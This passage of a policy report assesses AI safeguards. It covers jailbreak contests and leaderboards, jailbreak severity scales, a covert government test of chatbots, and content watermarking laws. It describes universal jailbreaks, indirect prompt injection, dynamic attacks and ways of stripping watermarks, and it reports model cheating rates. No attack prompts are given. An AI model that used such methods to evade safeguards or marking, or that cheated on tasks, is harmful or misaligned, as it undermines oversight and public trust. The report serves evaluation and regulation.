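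An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. If all 50,000 false alarms were among biologists' 200,000 legitimate requests, the filter would block a quarter of those requests while its overall false-alarm rate stayed at 0.5%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the blocked request. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A security researcher who needs the stronger model loses more from this than a student with a routine question, who may lose little. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

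### Making safeguards comparable

A regulator that receives a separate safety case from every developer will struggle to compare them, because each may choose its own attackers, tests and thresholds. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes seven recommendations to address this:

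1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards for each major way of offering the model, not once for the model as a whole.
4. State how the safeguards will become stronger as the model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier.
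5. Report how the developer reassesses the safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Give vetted researchers access to capabilities that the public version blocks.
7. Add other oversight wherever that access comes with looser restrictions.

The third recommendation accounts for cases where one model is released with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners with fewer. A single verdict on the model would be wrong for at least one of the products. The fourth recommendation matters because a developer that tightens safeguards only when a model reaches a new tier has no reason to tighten them while the model moves from the bottom of a tier to the top.

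GovAI recognises that these steps would not be enough. Most current tests examine the model and its filters, and leave out account checks and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore outlines questions about every layer and suggests combining the answers into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain attackers. One level might be enough against a novice working alone but not against a well-funded team.

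Such levels would be much easier for a regulator to use than a pile of test reports, but the answers are hard to combine. An excellent classifier could raise an average enough to hide useless identity checks, while a rule that the weakest layer sets the level would not account for layers backing one another up. GovAI has only sketched how to do this, so for now regulators would do better to ask for the separate results.

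A narrower common standard already exists. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a list of known attacks that any frontier model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that testers combine the attacks automatically and measure the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. FAR.AI calls the standard "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that fails has a serious problem, because attackers could use methods that are already public, but passing doesn't show that a model would withstand new attacks.

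### Grading a jailbreak

Regulators also have to react when someone defeats a safeguard after release. In June 2026 the US government had to react without an agreed way to measure how serious the failure was. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after its release, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

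Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute two weeks after the order.

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for such cases, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

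- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The total gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, assessors stop at the first question and rate it CJS-0.

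Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a flawed test of suitability. Suppose attackers can jailbreak either of two companies' models to plan the same attack, and no other tool can plan it. Each jailbreak would rate zero, because the attacker could get the same help from the other model. Neither company would have to act, although the public would be much safer if both did. A regulator should therefore also ask what attackers could do if every developer fixed the same weakness.

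CNAS would have the government grade the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposed scale overlaps with Anthropic's but also considers depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Officials would then choose a proportionate response, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. This would have helped in June, when the government used a very blunt measure against a jailbreak whose severity nobody had agreed on. It would also take the grading away from developers, who have an obvious interest in a low score.

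The industry has since moved towards a common scale. The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The framework scores each of four similar factors from 0 to 3 and also uses a moving baseline. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

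### Declaring the assumptions

A severity score, a safety case and a benchmark result depend on assumptions that a reader may never see. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to list these assumptions and defend them to outside experts.

Barnett and Thiergart start with three assumptions behind tests of existing models. The first is that the testers have thought of every route to harm. The second is that a model must be able to do the test tasks before it can do the dangerous thing. Otherwise, failing the tasks doesn't show that the model can't do the dangerous thing. The third is that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers who know the threats as well as attackers do might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse. They see no clear way to justify them for loss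 of control, because a model might find a route to harm that no human had considered.

Predicting what future models will do takes further assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough in training for developers to notice them and stop before the dangerous ability emerges. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption, since researchers can't predict whether there will be a gap between the warning signs and the ability, or how large it will be.

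The proposal is about testing capabilities, but it suits safeguards just as well. A developer could declare that its red-teamers were at least as skilled as the expected attackers, that the version they tested is the one on sale, and that no other product gives access to the same model. An inspector can check the last two claims within days, without running any tests. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend that developers include "defeaters", explicit statements of how the argument for safety could fail.

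Barnett and Thiergart go further and suggest that the law could stop development if a developer fails to justify its assumptions. They say nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions, so a strict version of this rule would halt work on frontier models whatever the tests showed. Some people would welcome that, but it is a much bigger decision than requiring disclosure. A regulator can require developers to declare and defend their assumptions without adopting a rule that stops development.

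### Do the numbers give false precision?

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at GovAI and AISI, decided against a numerical threshold in their safety case. They argue that developers can't yet measure the risk from frontier AI reliably enough to compare it with a number, and that such a comparison would suggest more rigour than the methods have. They prefer to ask whether the risk is "unacceptable", though they admit that the word is open to wide interpretation.

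The worked example supports this concern. A developer could report 0.2 incidents a year, and a busy official might approve the product because that is well below 0.5. The official would not know that the figure could as easily have been 2.

Clymer and colleagues, who also include AISI staff, describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution wherever the conclusion depends on the model's details.

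Their reply is stronger, because people still make guesses when they leave out the numbers. Suppose two officials agree that attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get past a safeguard, but one takes this to mean a 1% chance and the other 10%. If there are 1,000 would-be misusers a year, and 1% of those who get past the safeguard succeed, the first official is accepting 0.1 incidents a year and the second is accepting 1. The shared wording hides their disagreement about whether to approve the product.

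But Goemans and colleagues are right that a single figure should not decide the matter. A regulator should ask for a range for each input and find out which inputs could reverse the decision. In the example, strong safeguards beat weak ones under every change in the table, so the regulator can rely on that conclusion. The conclusion that strong safeguards are good enough is less reliable, because it depends on how many people try, how skilled they are, and whether they can go elsewhere.

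If the regulator assumed the worst about all three, almost no product would pass. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. It would be better to spend money on studying the inputs that matter most. A red team can estimate how quickly a public jailbreak would weaken the safeguards, and a survey of rival models can show whether a blocked user could turn to another one. The number of people planning a serious attack will remain a guess, and police and intelligence agencies are better placed to make it than an AI developer.

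## What have outside tests of safeguards found?

Outside testers are no better able to count would-be attackers, but they can measure how hard a safeguard is to get past. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

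However, some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes through a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

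Two systems are too few to show a trend, and biology is one of the most heavily defended fields. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily in other fields, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Seven hours is only about one working day, so the later system would delay an expert but not stop one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

### What a success rate per attempt means

A public contest in March and April 2025 tested many more models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest, which Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with sponsorship from AISI and several leading developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models, without knowing which model was which. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated jobs, and participants tried to make them break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's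 medical records. AISI and its US counterpart coordinated the judging. AI systems made the first decision, and human experts heard appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get models to break rules, and about 62,000 of them (3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke every type of rule that participants targeted. An attacker who keeps trying has a much better chance of succeeding at least once, especially if they reuse attacks that have already worked.

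Gray Swan and AISI collected 4,700 successful attacks and reused them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one try per rule, the attacks made models break between 20% and 60% of the rules. With ten tries, most models broke nearly all of them. Attacks on a model can therefore have a low average success rate even if the model offers little protection against someone who copies a known attack.

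The success rate also depends on what the testers count. The same contest had a success rate of 12.7% per session, since a session could include several attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest in which participants made 8,648 successful attacks, or 3.2% of their chats with the models but 12.8% of the attacks they submitted for judging.

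Success rates also depend on the participants' skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded in a November 2026 contest. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, so a contest with more beginners could have produced a lower rate without any change in the models. The fall from 3.4% in 2025 to 2.8% is therefore poor evidence that safeguards improved.

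Success rates are more useful for comparisons within one contest. In November they ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In 2025, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A regulator could conclude that agents that read outside documents need extra protection. A more capable model would not necessarily provide it, because AISI found that differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack.

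### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In a contest, people choose their own attacks, so some models may face stronger attacks than others. FAR.AI avoided this in July 2026 by using the same attacks on four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. The researchers combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

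The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and the other half were more openly harmful. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests in a field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed again, on all 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72.

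| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be sampling error. The dollar figures are less reliable, because they are based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and chooses attacks at random. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An experienced attacker might therefore need far fewer tries than the $58 estimate implies, while someone without the tools would first have to build them.

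Progress in one field also did not carry over to others. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none of them were universal on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

AI graders decided which attacks had worked. People checked 600 of the results and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the zeros for Claude and GPT do not rule out a jailbreak that works on most requests. If the errors were spread evenly, an attack that actually worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, and FAR.AI would not count it as universal. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not change the ranking, which is reasonable given the size of the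 gap.

The graders also did not check whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak count measures how often a safeguard fails to stop an answer, so someone would still have to estimate how much those answers help an attacker.

### What the Minimal Standard leaves out

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard with these results. To meet it, a model must withstand all of these attacks and any similar ones that are easy to find. Other developers already use defences that stop them, so a developer whose model fails cannot argue that current technology is inadequate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

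But version 1.0 covers only static attacks, which the tester prepares in advance. It leaves out dynamic attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because running them at this scale would cost too much. Dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, which are the most likely to pass.

*aiXamine* (2026), which tested somewhat older models, shows that a purely static test can be misleading. On one set of direct attacks, Claude 4.5 scored 99.5 out of 100, Grok 4.1 scored 99.1 and Gemini 3 scored 94.9. On an attack that adapted to the models' answers, Claude scored 96, Grok 38 and Gemini 20.

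FAR.AI's search was also small compared with the number of possible attacks. Its techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If one in a thousand combinations were a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, there would be over 100,000 working attacks, yet a random sample of 1,000 combinations would have a 37% chance of missing them all. The $14,000 figure is a minimum that depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, the minimum would be roughly ten times higher, although the model would be no safer.

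Other testers can succeed where FAR.AI's tools did not. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak of Fable 5 about a month before FAR.AI tested the model. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak before the model returned to the public, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, so FAR.AI's good result from the week of 13 July applies to the repaired model.

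Tests can also disagree because they count different things. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model was fully resistant. These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, because a model can answer some harmful requests even if no single jailbreak works on three quarters of them.

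### A covert test by government auditors

Most developers know when an outside organisation is testing their safeguards. But in spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Investigators ran one test on each chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid.

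MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that all four chatbots' safeguards blocked some requests, but GAO investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting attack plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps.

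Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO could not answer this because it had no comparison group, though it accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful. OpenAI objected that the report did not clearly separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own work. Both objections are fair, so the test is better evidence of weak safeguards than of a large increase in danger. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the chatbots.

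Google objected that GAO had tested earlier models. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI sent the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. That is some evidence of improvement, but a real attacker would change their approach after each refusal, as GAO's investigators did, rather than keep sending requests written for an older model.

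Because the tests were secret, GAO could also see how the companies treated a suspicious customer they did not know. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Four tests are too few to show how often account monitoring works, but a regulator could find out by repeating this kind of test regularly.

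### Tests of newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, after giving some outside testers early access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions with different safeguards switched on. In one benchmark, testers asked the model, acting as an agent, to evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous orders of synthetic DNA. With all the planned safeguards on, the model refused every request. With the biological classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions.

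The classifiers had masked a serious weakness in the model's own refusals. A tester with access only to the finished product would have recorded a perfect score and missed it. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI provided updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the updated model refused every request. This result supports giving testers early access, but the same benchmark revealed the problem and measured the repair, so the repair may not extend to other requests.

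Gray Swan's tracker compares GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 4 Neon, one of Google's new models. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against Astra and 5.7% of the time against Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. These gaps are much smaller than the one FAR.AI found between the companies' earlier models. However, Gray Swan counts individual successes instead of universal jailbreaks, so the smaller gaps do not show that Google has nearly caught up. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards in both fields also weaken under sustained pressure.

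Google did better on prompt injection, where Gray Swan's attacks compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 tries. That was the best result of any model, with Anthropic's models close behind. The tracker also found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. These cheating rates measure a tendency, so they do not show how well either model would resist a person trying to misuse it.

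### What a regulator can conclude

Outside testers can find weak safeguards and rank them. A regulator can act on a failure with some confidence, because someone with a working jailbreak can show it to the regulator and the developer, who can both check it. If testers find nothing, they have shown only that their own methods did not work on that version of the product within their budget. They cannot certify that the safeguards will hold against a more skilled attacker or a new method.

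A ranking can also mislead if it does not match the threat model. In *aiXamine*, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B had the highest overall score for resisting jailbreaks, at 99.5. That score is relevant to a company that runs the model as a public chatbot, but it offers little reassurance about a criminal who downloads the model and removes its refusals by fine-tuning.

Test results can also go out of date, so SecureBio now regularly repeats BioTIER, its benchmark of dangerous and harmless biology questions. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) shows that most models' results changed little between early October and early November 2026. But one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to answering 57%. After that change, a regulator relying on the earlier result would have underestimated how many harmless questions the model answered.

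Regulators should therefore repeat the cheaper tests after release. They could use a standard like FAR.AI's to find products that need immediate repairs, and save expert red-teamers for the products that pass. Independent researchers could do some of this work, but as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, testing for harmful answers can break a developer's terms of use. If a product also withstands the experts, the regulator should record who attacked it, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. A later tester will need those details to tell whether the product has become weaker or the attackers better.

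## Do labels and watermarks work against AI-made deception?

Developers mostly choose their own defences against jailbreaks, but China, India and the European Union now require companies to label or mark much of the content that their AI systems produce. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), the EU rules are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, large-scale manipulation and fraud. A mark can do that only if it survives until someone sees the content and then changes what that person believes.

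### Three ways to mark content

A visible label marks content as AI-made in a way people can see or hear, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a video or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. It requires no special software, but anyone can remove it by cropping the corner or cutting the first few seconds.

Signed metadata is a record of origin attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An AI tool writes the record, computes a short digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the content or the record, but it can't be done at all if someone has deleted the record.

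A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, made of tiny changes to a picture's pixels or a recording's sound frequencies. A detector for SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, can find the pattern even after someone crops, resizes, compresses or screenshots a picture, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A screenshot destroys metadata, so watermarks and metadata work well together.

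### How a text watermark works

A text watermark changes the choice of words. At each step, a language model usually has several suitable words available. Suppose a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours words from one half. In practice the division changes from word to word, so the text doesn't keep favouring the same words. A reader notices nothing, but a program with the key can count the favoured words.

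In 200 tokens written by a person, about 100 will come from the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the program counts 130, the count is about 4.2 standard deviations above the average (z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2). About one human text in 100,000 would score that high by chance, so the watermark is strong evidence that the model wrote the text.

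If someone paraphrases the text and the count falls to 108, the score drops to 1.1. About one human text in seven would reach that score by chance, so it is too low to identify the text as watermarked. A university could lower its threshold to catch the paraphrase, but it would then wrongly flag about 10,000 of every 70,000 essays that students wrote themselves, instead of about one.

The score depends on the text's length too. If 65% of the tokens come from the favoured half, as in the first example, a 50-token text scores only 2.1, while an 800-token text scores 8.5. The subject also matters, because factual passages and computer code offer fewer choices of token and so carry less of the watermark. Android Authority gives Anthropic's example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can correctly come next.

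Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in 2026. Its method is more complex than the one above, but the detector runs the same kind of statistical test, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*. Anthropic has not disclosed its settings, so outsiders cannot calculate how much text the detector needs or how often it will be wrong.

Some users objected that steering a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a computer scientist who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, according to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), a newsletter on EU AI law. The code therefore requires a watermark only in texts longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

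### What the EU, China and India require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as AI-made. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Companies must also tell viewers when they use AI to make deepfakes, and must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest if they publish it without human review. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

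Companies that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) agree to put both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark. They must also offer a free way to detect their marks. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, but must show the authorities that their methods are adequate.

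China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a visible label on content that could confuse the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and label any content that has it. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares that the content is AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is no metadata or declaration but the platform's own detector flags the content, the platform labels it as suspected AI-made.

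India amended its IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. The amendment covers AI-made audio and visual content that seems real, but not text. Services that let people create or share such content must label it prominently and add permanent metadata with a unique identifier, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns*. The metadata duty applies as far as is technically feasible. Large social media companies must also ask users whether an upload is AI-made and use technical tools to verify the answer. A company that knowingly breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

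| | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2026; December 2026 for older systems | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden marks | Required; the code specifies metadata and watermarks | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged | Metadata or similar, where feasible |
| Visible labels | On deepfakes and some published text | On content that could confuse the public | On all realistic synthetic media |
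| Platforms that only host content | Encouraged to keep marks | Must check for marks and add labels | Must not allow removal; large ones must verify users' declarations |

### India's techno-legal approach

India's rules apply its techno-legal approach by building legal duties into AI systems and platforms. MeitY describes techno-legal tools as a way to carry out policy "through verifiable methods", and suggests using them to authenticate content, protect privacy and reduce bias.

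For synthetic media, the law requires that viewers be able to recognise a realistic AI-made video. The company that runs the generator then programs it to add a label and an identifier to every video automatically. When someone uploads a video, the platform asks them for a declaration, and its software checks the file and displays the label.

The advantage is that compliance doesn't depend on each user's honesty, and an inspector can test it by generating a few videos and looking for the identifier. But software can apply only the part of a law that a program can check, such as whether a video has an identifier. It can't reliably tell whether the video misleads anyone. Users can also avoid the duty by using a tool without the code.

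The government explained the idea at greater length in a January 2026 white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which published it, describes its white papers as explanatory rather than formal policy. The paper therefore adds no obligations for companies beyond those in the IT Rules and other laws.

### How people remove marks

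Ordinary handling can remove many marks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a file can lose its metadata when someone converts it, saves it again or takes a screenshot. Heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove the text watermark. Infostart adds that a user can remove it by running the text through an open-weight model on their own computer, which would take little skill.

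Users can sometimes avoid the watermark through ordinary product settings, without any attack. Anthropic concedes that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a user changes how randomly the model picks words. The gap is small, since newer models don't have the problem.

The EU code treats many of these changes as routine. Bontcheva and colleagues list paraphrasing, repeated translation, screenshots, and printing and scanning among the "typical processing operations" that marks should withstand. Anthropic has signed the code and can comply even though its text watermark fails some of these tests, because the duty extends only as far as is technically feasible. For text, the law therefore requires something close to the best available method, which a student can still evade by paraphrasing.

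Platforms are the other weak point, because a generator's compliance doesn't help viewers if a social network strips the metadata from every upload. The AI Act does not make platforms responsible for marks on content that others create, and the Commission only "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks. The code's signatories agree to leave metadata in place when their own AI systems process a file, and to prohibit their customers from removing it. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee customers will obey.

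As written, China's and India's rules deal with this better because they apply to platforms directly. Any of the three governments could measure the problem by having inspectors upload 1,000 marked files to each large platform, download them again and count how many still had a working mark. This would cost little, and inspectors could repeat it every few months.

### How marks end up on the wrong content

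A watermark can also lead people to attribute a person's writing to AI. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) points out that text quoted from Claude can carry its watermark into another document. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that using Claude only to proofread, format or translate an article written by a person can also trigger the detector. For proofreading, the risk should usually be small because only Claude's corrections carry the watermark, but it grows with the amount Claude rewrites.

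The Commission's guidelines exempt spelling correction, light polishing and translation from the EU's marking requirement. Anthropic marks such text anyway because it applies the watermark in the model itself. A teacher or employer who treats a positive result as proof of cheating could punish someone for a use of AI so minor that EU law does not require a mark. Anthropic describes a detected mark as a signal, not as conclusive evidence.

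Deliberate forgery is a more serious threat. If someone could copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph of police violence, the police could point to the mark and dismiss the photograph as fake. The EU code requires companies to test their marks against copying as well as removal. Signed metadata is well protected against this kind of forgery because a forger would need the company's secret key, whereas forging a watermark only requires reproducing the pattern.

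A public detector lets a voter check a suspicious video, but it also lets a forger keep editing a file and checking it again until they get the result they want. The code advises companies to limit how many checks a user can make. It also allows them to restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead. Anthropic has restricted its text detector in this way, so an ordinary reader who suspects that Claude wrote an article cannot check it for the watermark. Anthropic's checker for files is open to everyone.

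Checking a text against more detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a journalist checks a human-written text against 100 companies' watermarks, and each detector wrongly flags one text in 100,000. The chance that at least one detector flags it is about one in 1,000. Signatories of the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is to include a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. This would avoid most of the unnecessary checks.

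### Do labels change what people believe?

A viewer can see an intact label and still be deceived. According to Uuk's summary of a Politico article, University of Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. This suggests that people notice and react to labels, but it is weak evidence that labels prevent deception. Someone may scroll past a labelled video because AI videos bore them, or share it less but still believe it.

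Viewers who are used to seeing labels on AI-made videos may also assume that a video without one is real. This could cancel out the benefit of labelling, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 40% of the fake videos on a platform come from tools that mark their output, and half of those still have a mark when the platform checks them. The platform then labels 20% of the fakes. Without labels, viewers would believe half of the fakes they saw. With labels, they believe only 30% of the labelled fakes, but 55% of the unlabelled ones. Overall, they still believe 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 55% = 50% of the fakes they see.

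If the platform labelled 80% of the fakes and viewers reacted the same way, the average would fall to 35%. The value of a label therefore depends heavily on the share of fakes that carry one. A regulator could measure viewers' reactions by showing labelled videos to one randomly chosen group and the same videos without labels to another. Both groups should also see unlabelled fakes and genuine footage, because testing only the labelled videos would miss the harm.

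### How governments decided that marking was suitable

The EU has the most thorough process of the three. The Commission's AI Office commissioned expert studies and consulted widely, independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, then judged it adequate. The Commission's guidelines also define four qualities that a marking system needs:

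- Effectiveness: people can use the system to recognise the company's AI-made content.
- Reliability: the detector gives accurate results on unaltered content of different kinds.
- Robustness: it still does so after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperability: it works with other companies' systems.

These are good questions, but the code sets no numerical pass mark for any of them. It explicitly has no quantitative measure of effectiveness, and a system counts as effective if people can access and understand the detector's results. Companies must measure error rates for reliability and robustness, but they can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A company that paraphrases its test texts only lightly could therefore report better robustness than a competitor with a better watermark and harder tests. Common technical standards were still in preparation when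 the grace period ended, according to the Chinese technology news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) from 凤凰网科技.

The code's tests also don't measure whether fewer people fall for fraud or impersonation, which is what the law is meant to achieve. They only measure whether a detector finds a mark and whether people understand the result. The EU has good grounds for thinking that companies can mark content, but much weaker grounds for thinking that marking will reduce deception by a useful amount.

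India required labelling before it had common standards for judging it. MeitY's November 2025 Guidelines acknowledged that malicious actors could bypass watermarks and similar tools, and called for a committee of experts to develop standards. Common standards for content authentication were still a medium-term task when MeitY summarised its plans on 15 February 2026, five days before the labelling rules took effect.

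India's draft rules had one requirement that was easy to check, that a label cover at least 10% of the image. The final rules require only a "prominent" label (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). This allows different designs, but two inspectors could now disagree about whether the same label complies. China instead issued a mandatory technical standard alongside its measures. Inspectors can use it to check whether a label has the correct form, but not whether the label makes viewers harder to deceive.

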